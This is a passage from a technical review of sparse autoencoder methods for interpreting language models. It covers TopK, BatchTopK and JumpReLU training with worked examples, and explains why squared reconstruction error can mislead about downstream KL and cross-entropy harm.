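TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to fix the average L0. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues generated clusters of points that filled different numbers of dimensions. TopK SAEs had high errors on clusters with more than $k$ dimensions, while ReLU SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters, at least to some extent.

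A TopK SAE can also overfit to the $k$ it was trained with. When Gao and colleagues let trained SAEs use more latents than in training, the reconstruction error fell slightly at first and then rose sharply. Adding a second reconstruction term that uses $4k$ latents to the loss largely solved this, but it slightly raised the error at $k$.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs. With $n$ inputs in the batch, the encoder keeps the $n \times k$ largest sums, wherever they occur. Suppose $k = 2$ and the batch has two inputs, with these encoder sums:

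| Input | Encoder sums | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.5, 2.2, 0.4 | 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 |
| B | 1.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.1, 0.3 | 1.1 |

Both methods average two latents per input, but BatchTopK gives A a useful third latent and drops B's weak second one. Because BatchTopK compares latents across inputs, an activation with larger entries overall also tends to get more latents, unless the experimenter first scales all activations to the same length.

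During training, a token's code depends on the other tokens in the batch. That would be awkward in use, so a fixed threshold replaces the ranking after training. Bussmann and colleagues set this threshold by averaging the smallest value that BatchTopK keeps in each of many batches. In the batch above, that smallest value is 1.1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the result as a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for all latents. L0 on new text is then close to $k$ but not exactly $k$.

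Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with $k$ between 16 and 64. At equal L0, BatchTopK had a lower squared error and a smaller rise in cross-entropy than TopK in nearly all comparisons. It used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few latents were the start-of-text marker, which carries almost no information. The researchers didn't test whether the latents were more interpretable. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the idea by sharing one budget across the layers of a language model. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

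BatchTopK autoencoders also have dead latents. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, more latents died at an L0 of 15 than at higher values, even with the auxiliary loss. These latents were still active occasionally, but so rarely that the training code counted them as dead. *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to training having settled into a poor local minimum.

### The penalty inside the activation function

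TopK has no sparsity penalty in its loss, but its activation function is the exact solution to a problem that includes one. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, start from the sparse coding problem, with any sparsity penalty $R$ in place of L1:

$$\min_{z}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz - b \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

A standard method for such problems, proximal gradient descent, repeats two operations. It takes a gradient step on the squared error, which gives a vector $u$, and then replaces $u$ with the solution of

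$$\min_{v}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - u \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(v)$$

The first gradient step from an all-zero code, with a step size of one, gives $u = D^\top(x - b)$. This is a linear function of the activation, like the encoder sums of an SAE. Replacing $D^\top$ and the constant $-D^\top b$ with learned weights and biases turns the first step of the search into an SAE encoder, and the penalty determines its activation function.

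If the penalty is L0, the solution is hard thresholding, which here keeps every value above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ at full size. (The threshold was $\sqrt{\lambda}$ in the earlier example because the squared error there had no factor of one half.) If $R$ instead allows at most $k$ active latents, the solution keeps only the $k$ largest values. All three penalties also rule out negative values. The table applies each rule to the five encoder sums from the TopK example.

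| Penalty | Activation function | Result for (1.0, −0.4, 2.0, 0.2, −1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with $\lambda = 0.3$ | ReLU, after subtracting $\lambda$ | (0.7, 0, 1.7, 0, 0) |
| L0 with $\lambda = 0.3$ | JumpReLU, with threshold 0.77 | (1.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0) |
| At most two active latents | TopK with $k = 2$ | (1.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0) |

A plain ReLU is the limiting case as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so an ordinary SAE needs the L1 term in its loss to become sparse. JumpReLU and TopK impose L0 within the encoder, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this explains why both do better than ReLU. TopK needs no gradient for the count because $k$ is fixed in advance, but a JumpReLU SAE needs an estimated gradient because it learns its thresholds with an L0 penalty in the training loss.

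JumpReLU and TopK give the same code in the table, and would for any $\lambda$ between 0.02 and 0.5. For an input whose second and third largest sums were 5 and 4, an L0 penalty would need a $\lambda$ between 8 and 12.5 to keep exactly two latents. TopK therefore behaves like an L0 penalty whose $\lambda$ changes between inputs to keep the count fixed. Lubana and colleagues derive the same result in statistical terms, and show that BatchTopK corresponds to a single $\lambda$ for the whole batch.

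However, a single step ignores the overlaps between latents, which a full search would take into account. If two latents have nearly parallel directions, TopK may use two of its $k$ places on them even though they contribute almost the same thing to the reconstruction. This is an example of the amortisation gap, which remains even when the count is fixed.

The implicit penalty also limits what a latent can represent. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), the longer paper by Hindupur and colleagues, describes ReLU and TopK as moving the encoder sums to the nearest point in a set of allowed codes. An SAE has trouble finding concepts that don't suit its allowed set. Zhu and colleagues object to the ban on negative values, which forces an SAE to use separate latents for the two ends of a contrast such as male and female. Without the ban, the same derivation gives an encoder that keeps the $k$ sums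 furthest from zero, positive or negative. In their tests on four language models, this version reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and did better overall on seven probing and steering tasks.

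## Training on L0 with estimated gradients: JumpReLU autoencoders

TopK needs no gradient for L0 because it fixes the number of active latents in advance. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead keep an L0 penalty in the loss and estimate its gradient. On a single input, L0 changes only when a latent switches on or off, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly, because raising a latent's threshold a little switches it off on only a few of them. Louizos and colleagues had to add random gates to get a smooth average, but here the variation between inputs is enough to make it smooth.

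### A learned threshold for each latent

A JumpReLU SAE has the encoder and decoder of an ordinary SAE plus one positive threshold $\theta_i$ per latent. If $a_i$ is the encoder sum, the latent's value is

$$z_i = a_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_i > \theta_i]$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a sum of 0.6 gives a value of 0.6 and a sum of 0.4 gives zero. The loss is squared error plus an L0 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_i > \theta_i]$$

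The threshold appears only inside the brackets, so a small change to it almost never affects the loss on a given input.

In the earlier example, one latent has to reconstruct a single number $x$, with $\lambda = 0.25$. If its encoder sum is exactly $x$, the latent should still be inactive at $x = 0.4$, but the loss on that one input provides no gradient for adjusting the threshold.

Now suppose that $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The latent is inactive when $x$ is below $\theta$, which adds $\theta^3/3$ to the average squared error, and it is active on the remaining fraction $1 - \theta$ of inputs. The average loss is

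$$\frac{\theta^3}{3} + \lambda(1 - \theta)$$

This is a smooth curve. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it falls from 0.25 at $\theta = 0$ to 0.167 at $\theta = 0.5$, then rises to 0.333 at $\theta = 1$. Its slope is $\theta^2 - \lambda$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, the same cutoff as in hard thresholding. Gradient descent on the average loss therefore moves the threshold to 0.5, which correctly makes the latent inactive at $x = 0.4$.

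### The gradient of the average loss

For a full SAE, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of the average loss with respect to one threshold:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\ \big|\ a_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

The last factor, $p_i(\theta_i)$, is the probability density of the latent's encoder sum at the threshold. If the threshold rises by a tiny amount $\delta$, the latent switches off on a fraction $p_i(\theta_i)\,\delta$ of inputs.

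For each of those inputs, the penalty falls by $\lambda$, but the reconstruction loses a contribution of $\theta_i d_i$. The expectation in the formula is the resulting average increase in squared error over inputs whose encoder sum is exactly at the threshold. For the formula to be exact, $\hat{x}$ must include the latent at half its value, $\theta_i/2$, so that $2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ equals the squared error without the latent minus the squared error with it.

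In the one-latent example, a latent at half its value leaves an error of $\theta/2$, so the expression equals $2\theta \cdot \theta/2 = \theta^2$. Each crossing costs $\theta^2$ and saves $\lambda$, which gives a gradient of

$$(\theta^2 - \lambda)\, p(\theta)$$

This is zero at $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$ whatever the distribution of $x$, provided some inputs fall near that value. The density determines only the size of the gradient. If a latent's encoder sums are rarely close to its threshold, the gradient is small even when the threshold is far from its best value.

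The best threshold also depends on the other active latents. Suppose a latent at its threshold of 0.5 has a direction of length one, and the other latents leave an error of 0.3 along that direction. With the latent on, the reconstruction overshoots by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04. With it off, the squared error is 0.09. Switching it off therefore adds 0.05 to the squared error, compared with 0.25 if the other latents had left the full 0.5 to reconstruct. If such inputs were typical and $\lambda$ were 0.1, gradient descent would raise the threshold, because switching the latent off would reduce the L0 penalty by more than it increased the squared error.

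### Estimating the gradient from nearby inputs

A batch of activations will almost never contain an input whose encoder sum is exactly at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the inputs in a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around it. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{|a_i - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2} \Big(2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) - \lambda\Big)$$

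where the sum runs over the inputs inside the window. This is a form of kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a probability density by counting the sample points near a value and dividing by the sample size and the width of the window.

The training code gets this estimate from a straight-through estimator, which substitutes a chosen value for a derivative that is zero or undefined. Inside the window, the code sets the derivative with respect to the threshold to $-1/\varepsilon$ for the count and $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$ for the latent's value. Outside the window, it sets both to zero. The forward pass doesn't change, so the SAE still uses the true jump and the true L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging these gradients over a batch gives exactly the density estimate above.

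No latent is ever at half its value during training, but the window includes inputs on both sides of the threshold, so the estimate averages over both cases. In the one-latent example, an input just above the threshold has no reconstruction error and contributes $-\lambda$ to the sum. An input just below it has an error of about $\theta$ and contributes $2\theta^2 - \lambda$. With equal numbers of inputs on each side, the average is $\theta^2 - \lambda$, the correct value.

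A wider window makes the gradient estimate less noisy but more biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scale the activations so that their average squared length is 1, and use batches of 4,096 inputs with a window of width $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If a latent's density at the threshold is 1, only about four inputs per batch would fall inside the window, so the estimate would vary a lot from batch to batch. A window of width 0.1 would contain about 410 inputs and give a much steadier estimate, but it would include inputs up to 0.05 from the threshold, where switching the latent off changes the loss by a different amount.

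The bias has a simple form when $x$ is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Averaging the contributions across the window gives $\theta^2 - \theta\varepsilon/4 - \lambda$ instead of $\theta^2 - \lambda$, so training settles at

$$\theta = \frac{\varepsilon}{8} + \sqrt{\lambda + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{64}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, a window of 0.001 gives a threshold of 0.5001, and a window of 0.4 gives 0.552. The wide window makes the SAE somewhat sparser than it would be at the minimum of the loss.

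Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several widths and chose 0.001, which worked well across models and layers. They suspect that the statistical literature on density estimation offers a more principled way to choose the width. Replacing the rectangular window with smoother shapes, which give more weight to inputs closer to the threshold, made little difference to the trade-off between L0 and fidelity.

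### The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds

In this scheme the L0 term trains only the threshold, while the encoder weights, biases and decoder learn from squared error alone. The same gradient estimate could also train the encoder, because the count depends on the difference between the encoder sum and the threshold. Lowering the sum by 0.01 has the same effect on the count as raising the threshold by 0.01. Rajamanoharan and colleagues choose to set the count's derivative with respect to the encoder sum to zero, and compare the result to TopK, where the encoder and decoder also learn only to reconstruct.

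Because the penalty never acts on an active latent's value, it causes no shrinkage. It also doesn't push decoder columns to tilt towards each other, as L1 did in the earlier two-feature example. However, a latent can stop receiving any gradient. If all of its encoder sums are below the window, the latent is never active, so squared error doesn't train its weights, and no input falls close enough to the threshold for training to lower the threshold.

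### Aiming at a chosen L0

With the loss above, the experimenter still has to find the right $\lambda$ by trial and error. Since the straight-through estimator provides a gradient for the count, it also provides one for any smooth function of the count. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this to train towards a target $T$:

$$\lambda \left(\frac{L_0}{T} - 1\right)^2$$

Suppose $T = 80$ and $\lambda = 1$. Switching off one latent lowers the penalty by about 0.006 on an input with 100 active latents, and raises it by about the same amount on an input with 60. Inputs with more than 80 active latents therefore push the thresholds up, and inputs with fewer push them down.

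The formula applies to each input separately, so it penalises variation as well as a wrong average. If the target is 80, two inputs with 40 and 120 active latents match it on average, but each has a penalty of 0.25. This makes the method a little more like TopK, although the count can still vary. On one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended close to their targets, and their trade-off between L0 and fidelity was similar to that of SAEs trained with the plain penalty.

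### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each. They trained the SAEs on 8 billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 9B, at three layers and three sites within each layer: the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the MLP (the block of neurons that follows attention). They trained the TopK SAEs with the auxiliary loss against dead latents. For the Gated SAEs, they tried both the original loss and one that weights the L1 penalty by the length of each decoder column.

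At the same L0, the JumpReLU SAEs raised the model's cross-entropy less than the Gated SAEs did, and as much as or slightly less than the TopK SAEs did. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this a mild improvement over existing methods. JumpReLU SAEs also take less compute to train, because they don't need the second decoder pass that Gated SAEs use or the partial sort of the encoder sums that TopK SAEs use.

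Some of the advantage over Gated SAEs may come from latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more of these latents, which tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser SAEs. Even at the highest L0, they made up less than 0.06% of latents, or at most 78 in a dictionary of this size. Their share of L0 could be larger, because 78 such latents would add at least 7.8 to the average number of active latents per token. With a lower cutoff of 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0.

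The gradient formula partly explains why an L0 penalty allows very frequent latents. A latent whose encoder sum is far above its threshold on almost every token has few inputs in the window, so the penalty hardly affects it. The flat part of the tanh penalty has a similar effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that changing the loss could remove these latents, but thought this might also bring JumpReLU's fidelity back towards that of Gated SAEs.

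To compare interpretability, five people each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs, without knowing the SAE's design. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether the latent responded mostly to a single concept. The distribution of answers was similar for all three designs, though with 135 ratings per design, the study could have missed a small difference.

An automated test used 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and used that explanation to predict the latent's activity on the same passages of text. The average correlation between predicted and true activity was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but the variation within each design was much larger than this difference. Latents from an untrained SAE had clearly lower correlations, so the test detects some effect of training.

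### Why other comparisons favour TopK

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had full results for only one language model, though they report that early experiments on Pythia models looked very similar. TopK did better in later measurements on Pythia-160M. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had released with SAEBench. The table gives its results for SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 8. A live latent is one that was active at least once on the test text.

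| L0, JumpReLU | L0, TopK | Rise in cross-entropy, JumpReLU | Rise in cross-entropy, TopK | Live latents, JumpReLU | Live latents, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 0.450 | 0.353 | 40.9% | 98.6% |
| 38 | 40 | 0.280 | 0.235 | 52.2% | 99.1% |
| 150 | 160 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 41.5% | 94.6% |
| 314 | 320 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 26.1% | 46.3% |

TopK's slightly higher L0 can't explain a gap as large as the one in the first row. The JumpReLU SAEs had far fewer live latents, whereas in the Gemma 2 9B comparison both designs had few dead latents. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the two designs performed almost equally well. At an L0 of around 80, both raised cross-entropy by 0.125.

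The length of training may account for some of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues describe 20.5 million tokens as about 4% of the training budget for the SAEBench SAEs, which implies roughly 500 million tokens in total, one-sixteenth of the 8 billion used for Gemma 2 9B. A 2025 forum post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, reports that the original recipe needs around 2 billion tokens, and that for about the first billion, L0 hardly falls and raising the sparsity coefficient seems to have no effect. The post's author had also never managed to train such an SAE on a toy model. This is one practitioner's experience, but a narrow window would help explain it, because few inputs in each batch would then give a latent's threshold any gradient.

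### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses the same jump and a similar straight-through estimator, but replaces the L0 penalty with a tanh penalty and lets the gradient reach all the SAE's parameters. Because the tanh penalty has a slope wherever a latent is active, it trains the encoder weights to make the code sparser, which the L0 penalty in the original scheme does not. However, the tanh penalty doesn't count active latents exactly, and it again slightly shrinks the activations of weakly active latents.

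Anthropic's window is also much wider, with $\varepsilon = 2$ for activations whose average length is $\sqrt{n}$. If the activations have 4,096 entries and the decoder columns have similar lengths in both recipes, this is about 0.03 on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' scale, or 30 times their window. The threshold starts at about 1.1, so at first every encoder sum between roughly 0.1 and 2.1 contributes to the threshold's gradient. By the calculation above, a wider window should give less noise and more bias.

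The small penalty on inactive latents described earlier also protects against dead latents, as do the starting biases, which Anthropic sets so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input at the beginning of training. Anthropic thinks this is important, though it had not tested every choice separately.

According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, this version trains about as easily as an L1 SAE. Changing the sparsity coefficient changes L0, training needs far fewer tokens, and the method works on toy models. In one toy model with a known number of active features, L0 stayed close to that number over a range of sparsity coefficients, though less reliably than with L1. The post doesn't test Anthropic's changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the wider window, the tanh penalty or the protection against dead latents.

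The post also gives a reason to prefer JumpReLU to BatchTopK, even though BatchTopK is easier to train than JumpReLU with its original recipe. BatchTopK applies one threshold to the whole SAE, while JumpReLU can learn a different one for each latent. If latents differ in how strongly they respond when their feature is absent, per-latent thresholds should separate signal from noise better.

### JumpReLU in public SAE collections

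Training SAEs on every layer of a language model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use SAEs that others have released. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Together they have more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a second collection, released in December 2025, of JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their training differed from the original recipe in three ways. It used Matryoshka training, which requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, and which Google DeepMind (2025) highlights as a way to find more useful concepts. It also used a quadratic L0 penalty and a separate penalty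 on frequency, which prevented very frequent latents from forming. JumpReLU therefore does not inevitably produce the excess of such latents seen on Gemma 2 9B.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, stay closer to the 2024 method. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with a window of 0.001, a sparsity coefficient of 1 and a target L0 of 80 or 160. They used 5 to 9 billion tokens, depending on the model, well beyond the point at which L0 begins to fall according to the forum post. On the smallest model, a target of 160 generally gave a smaller rise in cross-entropy than a target of 80, but explained variance hardly changed.

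Public collections of sparse autoencoders use both JumpReLU and TopK. Of the five that He and colleagues compare, their own and both Gemma Scope releases use JumpReLU, while Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK.

### Learning the shape of the activation function

Yin and colleagues take an SAE trained by someone else and replace its activation function with a learned ratio of two polynomials, setting negative outputs to zero. All latents share this function, so it adds only 18 coefficients and two scale factors to the SAE. It has no explicit thresholds, and a latent is active whenever the ratio is positive.

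A JumpReLU SAE has a different threshold for each latent, which a shared function can't reproduce directly, so Yin and colleagues first rescale the latents. They divide each latent's encoder weights and bias by its threshold, then subtract 1 from the bias and multiply the latent's decoder column by the threshold. Every latent then switches on when its encoder sum reaches zero, and the SAE's output is unchanged. The learned function starts as a close approximation of the jump, and training adjusts it along with the encoder and decoder.

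To keep L0 at its original value, they use a target penalty like the one above. Instead of a straight-through estimator, it relies on a soft count, in which a steep sigmoid replaces each on-off step:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{a_i - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the point where the learned function becomes positive, and $\varepsilon$ is again 0.001. The soft count has a real derivative, which also reaches the encoder, but it can differ from the true L0. An earlier version, based on the latents' outputs, gave values between 190 and 209 when the true L0 was 160. In another run, the soft count stayed at its target value even though almost every latent became active on strongly negative encoder sums. Yin and colleagues had to add another penalty to prevent this. The straight-through estimator avoids this mismatch because it changes only the gradient and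 keeps the count exact.

Continued training could improve an SAE even without a new activation function, so Yin and colleagues also ran the same procedure with the function frozen. The table gives the squared error, multiplied by 100, for SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. L0 stayed within 1.5% of its original value in every case.

| Original SAE | L0 | Original error | After training, function frozen | After training, function learned |
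|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

The learned function greatly improved the ReLU SAE and cut its rise in cross-entropy from 0.404 to 0.187. For the JumpReLU SAE, the error fell by only about 2%, and the rise in cross-entropy stayed at 0.116. When training started from ReLU, the function developed a smooth jump near zero, making it more like JumpReLU. At least on this small model, changing the activation function further seems to offer little improvement at a fixed L0.

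## Why equal reconstruction errors can harm the model unequally

The SAE designs described so far enforce sparsity differently, but all use squared error to measure fidelity during training. Squared error depends only on the distance between the reconstruction and the activation, not on the direction of the error. The language model's later layers are very sensitive to changes in some directions and barely sensitive to changes in others, so two reconstructions with the same squared error can have very different downstream losses.

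### How an error reaches the predictions

Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the reconstruction error. The later layers turn an activation into logits, one number for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. A small error changes the logits by about $\delta = Je$, where the matrix $J$ holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every entry of the activation.

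The KL divergence is zero when $\delta = 0$. It is never negative, so its slope there must also be zero, and the first term that remains is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top S\,\delta, \qquad S = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

*Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025), a paper on activation sparsity in language models, uses the same expansion. Substituting $\delta = Je$ gives

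$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top F e, \qquad F = J^\top S J$$

The expression $\delta^\top S\,\delta$ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. If an error raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities don't change. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and an error raises one logit by 0.2. The variance is 0.01, so the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.005, close to the exact value of 0.00499.

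The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. For a direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top F u$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to a small step in that direction. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that swapping $p$ and $q$ in the KL divergence gives the same quadratic term, so their order matters only for larger errors. The predictions may not be sensitive to some directions at all, because $J$ maps those directions to zero. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, describe steps in these directions as invisible to the output, and call the use of squared error in SAE training an "objective-metric mismatch".

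### Two errors of the same length

The formula is a local approximation, so this example uses two small errors, each of length 0.1. One is in a direction with sensitivity 10 and the other in a direction with sensitivity 0.1. The squared error is 0.01 for both, but the formula gives a KL divergence of ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05 for the first and ½ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for the second, a ratio of 100 to 1.

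Squared error can also rank two reconstructions in the wrong order. Suppose an activation has a component of 0.1 in the sensitive direction and 0.2 in the insensitive one, and the SAE can use only one latent. Squared error favors keeping the insensitive component because it is larger, even if losing the sensitive one harms the model more.

| Component left out | Squared error | Approximate KL divergence |
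|---|---|---|
| 0.1, sensitive direction | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.2, insensitive direction | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Training on squared error favours leaving out the sensitive component, which does 25 times as much harm to the predictions.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, write the average over many inputs as a product:

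$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e \rVert_2^2, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^\top F e]}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average sensitivity in the directions where the errors lie. Training on squared error reduces the last factor without regard to $\bar{s}$. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction and on every input, $\bar{s}$ would be constant, and squared error would be a perfect substitute for KL divergence for small errors.

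### Why cross-entropy can improve

The rise in cross-entropy has an extra term. If $r$ is the true distribution of the next token in a given context, then

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx (p - r)^\top J e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top F e$$

The first term is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones or the error does not affect the difference. Otherwise, reversing the error's sign also reverses the term's sign.

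In the two-token example, suppose the first token comes next 60% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 50%. An error that raises its logit by 0.2 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.015, because it moves the prediction closer to the true frequency. An error that lowers the logit by 0.2 raises the cross-entropy by 0.025. The KL divergence is 0.005 in both cases. Over many tokens, these gains and losses can partly cancel, so a small average rise in cross-entropy can hide larger changes to individual predictions.

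Gurnee (2024), in the forum post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers KL divergence because a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probabilities of all tokens, including incorrect ones. A commenter objected that changes to the probabilities of incorrect tokens may be noise that doesn't need explaining. Gurnee replied that KL divergence already gives little weight to tokens the original model considered unlikely.

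### Large errors and several replacements at once

The quadratic formula is reliable only for small errors. According to Bernas and colleagues, its inaccuracy is at most proportional to the cube of the error's length, provided the third derivatives stay bounded. Doubling an error therefore quadruples the estimate but multiplies the upper limit on its inaccuracy by eight.

SAE errors may well be too large for the model's sensitivity at the original activation to predict their harm. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by up to 101 units in various directions, where the average distance between two real activations was about 82. The KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly in a straight line. An earlier *Interim research report* by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) called the flat part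 an activation plateau. *Activation plateaus*, a later forum post, describes a more abrupt pattern when one moves gradually from one input to another, in which the output may hardly change for most of the way and then shift suddenly. Sensitivity measured on such a plateau can't predict the harm from an error that goes past its edge.

Replacing activations at several layers adds another complication. Suppose SAEs at two layers change the logits by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. To the same order of approximation, the KL divergence is

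$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_1^\top S\,\delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_2^\top S\,\delta_2 + \delta_1^\top S\,\delta_2$$

The total is twice the sum of the separate divergences if the two changes are identical, and zero if they are opposite. The second SAE also receives an activation that the first has altered, so its error may differ from its error alone. SAEs that score well individually therefore may not score well together.

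### How closely the two measures track each other

In practice, squared error often predicts downstream loss well. For each training method, Gao and colleagues compared SAEs on GPT-2 small that had an L0 of 128 and differed only in the number of latents. Both the KL divergence and the rise in cross-entropy followed a clean power law in the squared error, so making the SAE wider reduced squared error and downstream loss together.

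At the same squared error and L0, TopK SAEs had a lower downstream loss than the alternatives, including ReLU SAEs. If the local approximation holds, the model is less sensitive on average to the directions of TopK's errors. Comparing the designs by squared error alone would have understated TopK's benefit.

Raising $k$ after training also breaks the power law. When Gao and colleagues did this, squared error rose sharply, but the effect on downstream loss was milder.

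In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether some parts of the error do more harm than others. Using SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they split each error into a part that a linear map could predict from the activation and a part that it couldn't. They then added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the cross-entropy loss this recovered. The harm from each part was roughly proportional to its size, although the linear part may have done slightly more. This suggests that neither part is concentrated in unusually sensitive directions, although each could still contain a mixture of harmful and harmless errors.

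Reconstruction error and downstream loss can diverge much more when the method chooses what to keep by its effect on predictions. Bernas and colleagues decomposed the activations of seven language models using four methods older than SAEs, such as singular value decomposition. They learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each component, with a penalty on the total weight, and minimised either the squared error or the KL divergence. The table gives medians across the models. The normalised squared error is the fraction of variance unexplained.

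| Objective | Share of total weight kept | Normalised squared error | KL divergence, as a share of the original cross-entropy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.9% | 0.37 points |
| KL divergence | 6.6% | 0.959 | 2.0% | 0.80 points |

By squared error, the second reconstruction retained almost none of the variation in the activations, yet the model's predictions changed only slightly. It was still less faithful than the first in absolute terms, and the comparison used a single penalty strength and one target token per text. The result shows that squared error can be a poor guide to changes in the model's predictions when the errors can concentrate in directions to which the model is insensitive, but it doesn't show that an SAE could discard as much on ordinary text.

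Two reconstructions can also have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different information. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that linear predictors fitted to two such reconstructions can each outperform the other on some tasks. The proof uses two reconstructions that each get a different coordinate wrong by the same amount. On GPT-2 small, Deshpande added a term to the training loss to protect such linear predictions. In three pairs of training runs, the term reduced their distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing the squared error.

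The predictors in this test adapt to the reconstruction, which the language model's own layers can't do. Deshpande's SAEs met his criterion for being no worse than ordinary ones on average KL divergence, but they did worse on a task where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. So a reconstruction that preserves more information for a new predictor may not preserve the inputs that the existing layers rely on.

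*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) provides narrower evidence for the same point, from six SAEs at one site in the language model Gemma 3 1B. Across three behaviours, the fraction of variance unexplained on a prompt was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of how badly the SAE accounted for the joint effects of its latents. Neither measure is downstream loss, so this doesn't contradict the power law.

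### SAE errors compared with random errors

Gurnee asked whether SAE errors do more harm than other errors of the same size. He used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 32 times as many latents as dimensions. For each activation, he picked a random point at the same distance from it as the SAE's reconstruction. He then replaced the activation with the reconstruction or the random point and compared the model's resulting predictions on two million tokens.

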